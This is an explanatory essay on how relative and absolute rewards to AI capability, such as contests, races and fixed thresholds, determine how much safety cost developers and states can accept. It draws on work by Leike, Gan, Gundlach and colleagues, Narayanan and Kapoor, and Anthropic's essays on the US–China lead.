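# Relative and absolute rewards to AI capability, and what they mean for safety costs

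## What relative and absolute rewards are, and what counts as a safety cost

People build and buy AI systems for benefits such as profit, military strength, scientific results and hours saved in an office. An absolute reward to capability is a benefit that goes to anyone whose system is good enough for the job, however good other people's systems are. A relative reward goes only to whoever has a better system than a rival, or has one sooner. The difference matters for AI safety because making a system safer usually involves a safety cost, which can be lost capability, money or months of delay. An actor who has to stay ahead of rivals may be less able to accept lost capability or delay than one whose system only has to be good enough.

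The reward for filling in an insurance claim is about as purely absolute as any in office work. eCFR's *Timely claims payment*, the entry on Medicaid claims in the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a "clean claim" as one that the payer can process without getting more information from the provider or a third party. An AI system that fills in every box correctly produces a clean claim, and a system ten times as capable would get the hospital the same money. The payment also doesn't depend on what software other hospitals use.

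Trading shares against a faster firm is the opposite case, because whether a trader is fast enough depends on how fast the others are. When a share price moves on one exchange, the quotes on other exchanges are briefly out of date, and the first trader to reach them takes the profit. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, studied nine weeks of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the failed messages of traders who came too late. They found about 537 such races a day in the shares of each of the hundred largest companies. Most often the winner beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A decade earlier, traders commonly measured the same race in thousandths of a second, so equipment that could win then would have no chance now.

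### Three kinds of reward

Researchers have described parts of this distinction under several names. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat performance thresholds and ceilings separately from zero-sum competition. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call a reward "positional" when it depends only on rank, as with a government contract that goes to the best-performing model. The threefold division below combines these ideas with economic models of races between AI developers. None of the sources presents the division in this form.

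**The fixed threshold.** The payoff depends only on reaching a set level of capability. Write *c* for an actor's capability and *T* for the level the task requires:

reward = 1 if *c* ≥ *T*, and 0 otherwise

Capability beyond *T* earns nothing more, and the formula does not include rivals. Harm can follow the same pattern. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that can guide a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Most of the damage becomes possible once some model reaches that level, and further improvement may matter much less.

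A **first-to-cross race** also has a fixed level, but the prize goes to whoever reaches it first. The reward is therefore absolute in level but relative in time. Patents work roughly like this, since an invention has to meet the standard before anyone else's does, but need not be the best possible version. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives a more drastic example. Suppose that some level of performance sets off self-improvement rapid enough to give one project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A project whose system is twice as capable as a rival's at half the price still loses if it needs 100 days longer, because the rival's system only has to be above the trigger level.

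**The continuing contest.** The payoff depends on being more capable than a rival at the same moment, and the question opens again whenever either side improves. Economists usually describe such a contest by a probability of winning. If the two sides have capabilities *c*₁ and *c*₂, the chance that side 1 wins is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*c*₁ − *c*₂)/*s*))

When the two are level, the exponent is zero and each has a 50% chance. The number *s* sets how much a gap changes those chances. A small *s* means high contest sensitivity, so a slight lead makes winning very likely, and as *s* approaches zero, any lead makes it certain. When *s* is very large, each side's chance stays close to 50%. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve, with a gap of 400 points corresponding to odds of ten to one.

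The meaning of *s* varies with the case. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, where *s* represents uncertainty about the technology. On the London exchange, the noise comes from small random delays in the exchange's computers. Aquilina and colleagues found that in about 4% of races the winner's message had arrived slightly later than the first loser's, so even this contest is not perfectly sensitive.

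The logistic formula is a substantive assumption. *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) lists it as one of several standard contest success functions, which economists use to turn competitors' efforts into chances of winning. In the logistic form, only the difference between the two sides' strengths matters, so a side at 95 against 100 has the same chance of winning as a side at 15 against 20. A common alternative uses the ratio of their strengths, which makes the same five-point gap matter far more to a weak side than to a strong one. Nobody has a natural unit for AI capability that would settle which form is right, so the numbers that follow illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates.

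For races, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts arrival dates where the capabilities were. With two developers arriving in months *t*₁ and *t*₂, the chance that developer 1 takes the prize is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*κ*(*t*₂ − *t*₁)))

where *κ* (kappa) is contest sensitivity per month. Only the gap between the dates counts: if everybody arrived a month earlier, nobody's chances would change. At *κ* = 0 the prize is a lottery. As *κ* grows, the formula approaches the strict first-to-cross race, in which the earliest arrival takes everything. Gan uses a value in between, 0.075 per month, at which a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals then has a 55% chance of the prize, where it would have had one in three. The reason for a middling value is that arriving first helps in a commercial market without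 deciding it, since customers can switch to a later model. But 0.075 is no measurement. Gan chose it so that the labs in the model would put half of their computing power into capability research.

### What five points of safety cost

Suppose two rivals each have a system with a capability of 100, on a task whose threshold is 80. One adds a safety measure that lowers its system's capability to 95.

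The effect of giving up five points depends on how capability is rewarded. If the reward is for passing a fixed threshold, the system is still 15 points above it and its owner receives the same payoff as before. If the reward is a contest with *s* = 2, the careful rival's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 7.6%. With *s* = 20, it falls to about 44%. For two evenly matched rivals and small losses of capability, each point given up lowers the chance of winning by roughly 1/(4*s*), which is 12.5 percentage points when *s* = 2 and 1.25 when *s* = 20.

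Knowing that a reward is relative is therefore not enough to determine how large the safety cost is. If the outcome of a contest is not very sensitive to differences in capability, competitors have considerable room for safety. The same is true in Roussel and colleagues' model, which treats safety as "a tax on capability". A state that pauses while an equal rival races keeps about an 18% chance of winning at the lower of the two noise levels they plot. Doubling the noise raises that chance to about 32%.

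A lead also reduces how much safety lowers a side's chance of winning. Suppose the careful side had started at 110 against a rival at 100, with *s* = 2. Giving up five points for safety would lower its chance of winning from about 99% to about 92%, a much smaller drop than from a level start.

A small sacrifice for safety can also lose an actor an entire absolute reward. An actor at 83, facing the same threshold of 80, drops to 78 when it gives up five points, and gets nothing. In the contest with *s* = 20, a side that started level with its rival and gave up five points would have kept most of its chance of winning. Under absolute rewards, actors well above the threshold lose little by giving up capability for safety, but those just above it can lose more than they would in any contest.

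If both rivals give up five points, they stand at 95 each, still above 80, and the contest returns to 50–50, so neither has lost anything relative to the other. This is why a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor equally, can mean only a small loss for each of them even when the same restraint by one side alone would mean a very large loss for that side.

### Three kinds of safety cost

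A safety cost is anything an actor gives up to make an AI system safer. Many writers use the term "safety tax" or "alignment tax". Alignment is the work of getting a system to pursue what people intend. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site, defines the alignment tax as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. "Safety cost" is slightly broader because it also covers measures such as security, testing and staged release.

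Safety costs can be measured in more than capability points. The three kinds of safety cost come from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post Jan Leike wrote around the end of 2022, when he led safety work at OpenAI. Kokotajlo's essay had earlier drawn a similar distinction between systems that compete on performance, on cost and on date.

Safety work has a **performance cost** when it makes a system worse or more expensive. If a model scores lower on a task after safety work, the cost is the drop in score. Leike suggested measuring how much extra computing the safer model needs, each time it runs, to match the old performance. This measure is easier to convert into money. If the model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the cost is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 130% of the original computing, a cost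 of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, an error that a reader pointed out under *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a forum post about it.) The cost can be negative when the training that makes a model safer also makes it more useful.

A **development cost** is money and effort, such as researchers' time, computing power, and pay for the people who rate a model's answers. Most of it comes before release, whereas a performance cost recurs every time the system runs.

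A **delay cost** is time lost before a model can be used. Leike, who credited Richard Ngo with framing this kind of tax, measured it from when a developer has a trained model to when it has one aligned well enough to deploy. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, this took about nine months. By the time he wrote the post, Leike thought three months would be enough because the team could reuse data and code.

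Each kind of safety cost does the most harm under different conditions. Performance costs hurt most in contests, where they directly reduce *c*₁. Leike thought that even a 10% performance cost might be prohibitive in the market for language models, because customers can easily switch suppliers. The post's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. This is weak evidence, and Leike called it a correlation because the products differed in other ways. The argument doesn't apply to uses where a system has no market rival, and Leike included automated alignment research among these. In a first-to-cross race, a performance cost does no harm as long as the system still reaches the threshold in time.

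Delay does the most harm in races where the first to finish takes the whole prize. In such a race, a developer level with a single rival would lose everything by waiting either three or nine months. With Gan's sensitivity, its chance of the prize would fall from 50% to about 44% if it waited three months, and to about 34% if it waited nine. A hospital that waits three months for a safer claims system loses three months of savings, then gets the same reward as everyone else.

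How much development costs matter depends less on the type of reward than on whether the lab's budget is tight. In Gan's model, a lab divides its chips between serving customers, capability research and safety research, so a lab with no chips to spare can do safety research only by accepting slower progress or poorer service. But a project that can easily raise money is barely affected. Kokotajlo, for example, thought high costs would be a minor problem for the first project able to build a world-changing system, since investors or a government would rush to fund it.

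When many suppliers pass the threshold for doing a job well enough, buyers have no reason to choose between them on quality, so they may choose on price. A claims processor with expensive safety work could still lose customers to a cheaper one, even though both fill in the form perfectly. Kokotajlo remarks that most competitions are of all three types, to varying degrees, which is a good reason not to assign a whole industry to one type.

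One kind of safety cost can also become another. If both rivals gain two points of capability a month, a developer that holds each new system back for two and a half months always fields a system that is five points behind, which in a contest is equivalent to a performance cost of five points. A developer with enough money can shorten a delay by spending more. The safety costs an actor can accept therefore depend on the reward it seeks, its distance from the threshold or from its rival, and which of these costs it can exchange for another.

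The answers to three questions depend on which kind of reward matters most in practice. The first is how much an actor can do for safety before it loses the reward. The second is who has reason to race, given that some actors are already past the level they need and others gain only by being ahead. The third is which agreements can hold, since an actor that loses little when everyone shows restraint may lose nearly everything by showing it alone. There are at least three competing views on which kind matters most.

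## The view that the lead decides

Some people think the AI rewards that matter most are relative. They can accept that a system for processing claims only has to be good enough, but they point to war, world markets and political power, where whoever falls behind may lose something for good. They argue that the largest prizes are won in contests, and that because AI is general, a lead in AI becomes a lead in many of these contests at once. They add that a lead may also grow by itself, and that whoever is ahead has time to spend on safety, while those behind do not.

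The most extreme version of this view comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* first defined a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one project to dominate the world. If such a lead is possible, every other reward is small by comparison, because the winner decides what everyone else may keep.

In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the book, one reader suggested Cortés and Pizarro as precedents, since each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that disease and local allies accounted for much of their success. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if AI made it a thousand times as productive, and thought governments were more likely to seize a rich firm's assets than to submit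 to it. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Bostrom's argument therefore depends on rapid AI progress as well as a lead. A rival six months behind has systems that are nearly as good if AI improves slowly, but it may never catch up if a decade of progress happens in those six months.

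### Prizes that go to whoever is ahead

A government can want a lead in AI without believing it would bring world domination. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House reasoned that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compared the competition to the space race and promised to remove regulations that slow developers down. In the announcement, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable".

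The space race is an odd model for dominance, though, because a race to the Moon ends when somebody lands, while a country has to maintain dominance year after year. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, whereas the company expects an ongoing contest between the US and China. The difference matters for safety because a country in an ongoing contest has to regain any part of its lead that it gives up.

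Anthropic argues that a lead of some months would matter militarily, because a government could within weeks field a new model that is better at autonomous targeting or at coordinating drone swarms. The company's Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

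The argument about political power fits this view less well. Anthropic fears that AI will replace the human enforcers that authoritarian governments have always depended on. But to watch its own citizens, a government only needs a system good enough for the job, and a better American model doesn't make that system work worse. An American lead might still delay the harm or slow the export of such tools.

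Markets are also only partly contests over who has the most capable model. In the scenario Anthropic most wants to avoid, Chinese companies win customers in poorer countries by offering second-tier models that are cheaper and still effective.

### From one lead to many

A lead in AI might help almost anywhere, unlike a lead in a single weapon such as tanks. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a Wall Street Journal opinion article from January 2025, predicted that by 2027 AI would probably outdo Nobel laureates in most scientific and engineering subjects, and would be able to do whatever a person can do through a computer. Anthropic adds that such systems will speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in other technologies with military uses.

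If this is right, safety costs are higher than they appear when we consider only one use, because a state that holds back a general model weakens its position in every contest where it would have used that model.

However, a better model is useful only if people adopt it. The White House itself wrote that slow adoption, particularly in large organisations, is often more of a bottleneck than a lack of models. Anthropic also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. The second step therefore holds only if the leader also adopts AI quickly.

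The third step is that a lead tends to grow. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and discover better training methods, and its models then help to build their successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this last effect had made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer. A rival with fewer chips would fall further behind each time the cycle repeated.

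So far the effect on the gap between countries has been modest. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026. Yet Anthropic estimated that American models lead by only "at least several months". It blames the small gap on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and "distillation", in which a lab trains its own model on answers from another lab's model. If so, a lead may compound only if the leader can keep its chips and its models' answers away from rivals.

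### Who wants the lead, and for what

Some people want the lead for the power that comes with it. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this and similar appeals. In one of them, an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that a Chinese victory is the greatest risk AI poses. Transformer's reporters note that the people promoting this story benefit from it.

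Others want the lead so that they can work on safety without falling behind. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) warned that sharing source code and scientific results might narrow the gap between rivals just as advanced AI arrives. A developer could then win only by giving up every safety method that takes time or reduces performance.

Amodei wants the lead for both reasons. In September 2026 he wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again rejected a halt because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still argues for slowing down in both essays, and holds that coordinated slowing can gain time without giving up the American lead or any company's commercial advantage.

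People who want power would keep an extra month of lead, because a bigger lead improves their odds in the next round, while people who want safety would give it up to make AI safer. Until they face that choice, both groups will ask for the same export controls and data centres, so it is hard to tell them apart by the policies they support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Still, Anthropic has since given up some of its lead by delaying the training of its next model for at least six weeks.

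An actor that wants power may also pay for safety. The White House plan includes research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on control, because officials can't rely on unpredictable systems in defence. An actor that cares only about winning will still pay for safety work that makes its weapons usable, but it has much less reason to pay for work that mainly protects other people.

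### The lead as a safety budget

Suppose a leader is six months ahead, meaning that its rival needs six months to build what the leader has now. If the leader stops improving its systems to test and repair them, the rival catches up after six months. The leader can therefore add up to six months of delay without falling behind. A laggard has no lead to use up, so if it is six months behind and stops for two, it ends up eight months behind.

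Six months is the best case, because the rival may speed up when it sees a chance, or copy some of the leader's results. Let *L* be the lead in months, *K* the months of progress the rival gains by copying, *M* the lead that the leader wants to have left at the end, and *a* the rival's speed compared with before. The longest delay is then

delay = (*L* − *K* − *M*) / *a*

With a six-month lead, some invented but plausible values give these results:

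| While the leader waits | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| The rival keeps its old pace | 6 months |
| The rival works 25% faster | 4.8 months |
| The rival copies two months' worth of progress | 4 months |
| The rival does both | 3.2 months |
| The rival does both, and the leader wants to stay one month ahead | 2.4 months |

A leader gains no extra delay by slowing down instead of stopping. At half speed, a six-month lead lasts a year, but a year at half speed delays the leader's work by only six months. If the rival works 25% faster than the leader's normal speed, half speed gives less delay than a full stop. The rival draws level after eight months, by which time the leader has gained four months of delay, compared with 4.8 months from a full stop.

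*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap between the countries at "several months or more".

A single company therefore has much less time to spend on safety than its country does. Suppose three American labs are within two months of each other and at least six months ahead of any Chinese lab. If the first lab waits alone, an American competitor catches up within two months, but if all three wait together, they have at least six months before a Chinese lab catches up. This helps explain why Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, with help from governments where the law would hinder an agreement.

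Six months may not be enough, and people who take the risks seriously differ by a factor of ten or more on how much time is needed. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises later work in which Bostrom favours moving quickly until a very capable system exists and then pausing, perhaps for weeks to months. Safety research should progress fastest during that pause, because researchers would have the real system to study. Current leads could allow a pause of that length. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That is longer than the current lead over China, but it matches the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants the US to build by 2028.

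In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No foreseeable lead is that long. Lifland would pause research and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the US continue only if China refused, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

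Building a lead can also reduce the time it was meant to provide. Suppose two evenly matched rivals would both reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months. If one sprints and arrives in 18, it has six months for safety work on the finished system before the other catches up. If its sprint also spurs the other to arrive in 21, only three months remain, and the world has three months less to prepare. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to pull others towards better safety practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this influence does not justify the acceleration, because the practices Anthropic sets as an example are still far from adequate.

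### Whether a lead calls for haste

Many people conclude from the existence of contests alone that safety costs should be as low as possible. One team in a debate among Harvard students, reported in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (2026), argued that the greatest danger is technological inferiority, so an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, similarly argued that a pause by the US alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

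But a large lead is also a reason for caution. Amodei tells people who cite China as a reason not to slow down that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz agrees. In Roussel and colleagues' model of two states, a frontrunner that fears catastrophe enough will sometimes pause even while the laggard races, because the frontrunner is likely to win anyway. The pressure to cut corners is greatest when the two are almost level.

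Rushing may not even improve a side's position. If a leader and its rival both skip three months of testing, the gap between them stays the same. Both get less-tested systems three months sooner, and if one side loses control of its system, the other may suffer too. The opposing team at Harvard made a similar argument, that speed by itself doesn't produce security.

But the two sprints don't always cancel out. A rival can respond by cutting safety work only if it does some. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The others may do safety work they don't publish, but if these labs have little safety work to cut, an American sprint could widen the lead. That would benefit someone who wants the lead for power, but someone who wants it for safety would have given up three months of testing to gain at most three months in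 which to do it later.

The case for moving quickly is therefore strongest between close rivals. By Amodei's figures, the closest rivals are American companies, and the US government could apply the same rule to all of them.

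## The view that enough capability decides

Other people think that most of AI's value comes from reaching thresholds of capability. If they are right, a hospital or a country that gets a capability a year after its rivals loses a year of use and not much else, so it can take the time to be careful.

In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) compares language models with airliners. Passenger planes got faster for decades, and in about 1965 Boeing was giving a supersonic airliner priority over the 747. Sixty years later airliners still look like the 747, because halving Atlantic crossing times wasn't worth the extra cost and noise. Raffel thinks many everyday uses of language models may be near a similar ceiling. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to fix a small display fault in an app, the model built its own system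 for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better.

Air forces did buy supersonic aircraft, though, because a fighter has to catch or escape other fighters. The comparison works for passengers, for whom a certain speed is enough, and the disagreement is about how many users of AI are like them.

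### Why a small budget catches up

People who expect lasting leads often cite money because few companies can pay for the largest training runs. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a large budget buys only a temporary advantage. They imagine a developer who spends $1,000 every year to train a "meek" model, and a rival who starts with the same budget but keeps increasing it.

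They measure both models by their loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Loss falls as a power of the computing that goes into training:

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here *C* is the number of calculations in the training run, and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computing can lower, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much computing removes about 30% of the loss above the floor. The next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what remains, which is a smaller reduction.

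A fixed budget still buys more each year. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar pays for 1.4 times as much computing every year, and that better algorithms make computing 2.8 times as effective. Together these multiply the meek developer's effective computing by 3.92 a year. The big spender gets both improvements and also multiplies its budget by 3.57, so its effective computing grows about 14-fold. After *t* years the gap in loss is

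gap = *A* × *C*₀^(−*α*) × (3.92^(−*αt*) − 14^(−*αt*))

where *A* is 1070, *α* is 0.155 and *C*₀ is the computing that $1,000 bought at the start. Both terms in the bracket shrink towards zero. The big spender's term shrinks faster, which opens the gap, but once it is close to zero there is little left to gain and the meek model closes in. Setting the derivative to zero gives the date when the gap is widest:

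*t* = ln[ln(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57) / ln(1.4 × 2.8)] / (0.155 × ln 3.57)

The two inner logarithms are 2.64 and 1.37. Their ratio is 1.93, whose logarithm is 0.66, and dividing by 0.197 gives a little over 3.3 years. With a starting point of 10²⁰ calculations, which is what the paper's prices imply for $1,000, the formulas give these values:

| Years | Big spender's budget | Loss of the meek model | Loss of the big spender's model | Gap |
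|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 2 | $12,700 | 2.26 | 2.08 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that $1,000 was a leading budget in 2017, which puts the widest gap in 2020. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the same equation puts the peak about nine years after the start (they give about ten), in 2026 or 2027. The earlier date would mean the meek developer has been catching up for six years, and the later one that it is only about to start.

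In this model, the meek developer falls further behind in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. It needs nearly ten years to reach the level the big spender reaches in five, and more than nineteen to reach the level the big spender reaches in ten. It still gets any absolute reward eventually, but in a race to cross a threshold first, it would lose by a wider margin the further away the threshold was.

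The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the new algorithms. If the meek developer got cheaper hardware but no better algorithms, the gap would peak after nearly six years, and in the long run it would halve about every thirteen years instead of every three. Secrecy could therefore make the convergence too slow to matter, although it wouldn't stop it.

Most people will never train a model, and people who only use models catch up much faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they had. At that rate, a user on a fixed budget can soon afford the best model available, which closes the gap. The evidence of catching up is also stronger for users than for those who train models. On a public leaderboard, models costing between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (pieces of words) had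 moved very close to the best models at any price. For training, Gundlach and colleagues had no figures on computing power, so they used model size as a rough substitute. They call those data inconclusive, and if anything the gap appeared constant or growing.

Loss is also not the same as usefulness. If one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 98%, the first completes 37% of hundred-step jobs without a mistake and the second 13%. Gundlach and colleagues find that a developer that spends more keeps its advantage longer when a task needs several correct answers in a row. Fogelson and colleagues have since proved theorems about which measures of capability converge.

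### Slow adoption

A head start matters less if nobody can use a new model quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building products, and both from the slower work of changing how people and organisations operate. Electric power had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

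Access to AI is also different from use. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. (OpenAI then raised that figure by having GPT-5 switch to a thinking model automatically, so some delays in adoption are easy to remove.)

If a country needs twenty years to reorganise its offices and hospitals around AI, getting each model six months late makes little difference. A rival that reorganises faster can overtake it with worse models. The White House and Anthropic both concede part of this argument when they worry about slow adoption.

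Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that this argument holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves AI. Amodei's report that AI has drastically sped up AI research is therefore a reason not to rely too heavily on the argument.

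The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra debated Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He agreed with her that his views would change substantially if AI companies rapidly began to let their own systems lead teams, decide on purchases and move large sums of money. Cotra worries that companies will use AI almost entirely to build better AI, so that the outside world notices little until the effects arrive all at once.

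### Whether the largest prize exists

Slow adoption does not reassure a government that expects the first country with AGI to dominate all others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the most competent people in every field of thought. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being first would bring such dominance.

Advocates of racing seem to imagine a level of capability that defeats everything below it. If progress is more continuous, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In the logistic formula, *s* would be large, so a small lead would have little effect on the outcome. A large lead is hard to get because rivals can steal models. AI companies' security is generally thought to reach the second or third of five levels, and only the fifth stops a determined, well-funded state.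 A rival that fears being dominated may also sabotage or bomb data centres. Very rapid self-improvement could open a larger lead, but would also make it more likely that nobody controls the resulting AI.

If winning doesn't bring decisive dominance, losing is much less frightening, because the losers can catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Anthropic, wouldn't call such an open-ended competition a race: "there is no GDP race".

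They set out the argument with payoffs to one country, where only the order of the numbers matters:

| | As advocates of racing see it | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone because they doubt it would bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, though it is still never worse than holding back. It gives the same result if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races.

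Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. If we take the corrected numbers literally, restraint is the better choice when it lowers the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for example from 60% to below 40%. Doubts about the prize can't settle whether restraint would influence China or the US that much, because that is a question about diplomacy.

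### The price of waiting

If being second does little harm, the main drawback of safety measures is that they delay AI's benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give this delay as one reason to move fast, since AGI that does what people intend could cure diseases and raise incomes.

The losses from delay can be large. As an invented example, suppose a medical system would save 10,000 lives a year and add 1% to the income of a country that earns $30 trillion a year. Three months of extra testing would mean about 2,500 more deaths and $75 billion in lost income. But suppose the system might also cause a disaster that kills a million people. The testing would then save more lives on average than the delay loses if it lowered the chance of that disaster by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

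Slow adoption reduces the harm of a developer's delay only in some cases. If a clinical trial takes six years, a drug that AI discovers three months late still reaches patients three months late. Delay does less harm when the drug would have had to queue anyway, or when a hospital can use the time to make changes it needs before it can use the system. Kapoor and colleagues want to shorten clinical trials, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Speeding up these later stages could make up for some of the time that a developer spends on safety.

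A cautious developer can't protect the world for long by itself, because the convergence in capability that limits the disadvantage of being second also spreads dangerous abilities. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which a few large organisations are well ahead of everyone else and can work out safety procedures. Once it closes, individuals may have access to abilities such as help with designing biological weapons. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that withholding powerful models gains at most a few months. They would use that time to build defences, such as by repairing hospital software and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

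### Exceptions

Gundlach and colleagues don't expect convergence everywhere. In adversarial settings, a competitor can win by finding situations its opponent can't handle, and a tiny difference can decide the outcome, as on a running track. If loss were the measure of strength and *s* were 0.02, the small gap left after ten years in the table above would still give the big spender about a 99% chance of winning. In some games, a player whose computing power keeps growing may keep pulling ahead, though its lead may shrink again as both sides approach perfect play.

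Their other exception concerns what models learn from. The two developers converge because both are approaching the same fixed target, human text. But reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and training on model-generated data can teach skills that human text doesn't contain. Developers now rely heavily on both, so the assumption of a common floor is weaker for today's models than for models trained on the kind of data the paper's equation describes.

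Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers are an exception to slow adoption, because a criminal can use a new model without first reorganising a company. Some goals are also relative by definition. Narayanan told Cotra that he doubts whether "running a successful company" is a capability an AI could have, since success means outperforming other companies, which can use the same AI. He and Kapoor see similar contests in law and scientific research, where competition can absorb the gains from AI. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use it to file twice as many documents, neither side is better off and the judge has twice as much to read.

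## The view that it depends on the task

Lawyers also do work in which the other side hardly matters. A court form only has to be complete and on time, while an argument in court has to beat the opponent's, and the same lawyer may use AI for both. Some researchers therefore think that no single kind of reward dominates, even within one profession. On this view, a developer with less money can catch up in some tasks and stay permanently behind in others.

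### How falling costs change a lead

Pilz and colleagues begin with the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. By 2021 it cost $5, thanks to cheaper chips and better algorithms.

The fall in cost means that more people can afford any given level of performance (the access effect) and that any given budget buys a better model (the performance effect). Companies that could already spend millions therefore move ahead while others reach their old level. Pilz and colleagues imagine a new capability that appears above some level of performance. A large company gets it first and has a monopoly for a while. Later a smaller company can afford it, and eventually an individual can, but by then the large company has much better models.

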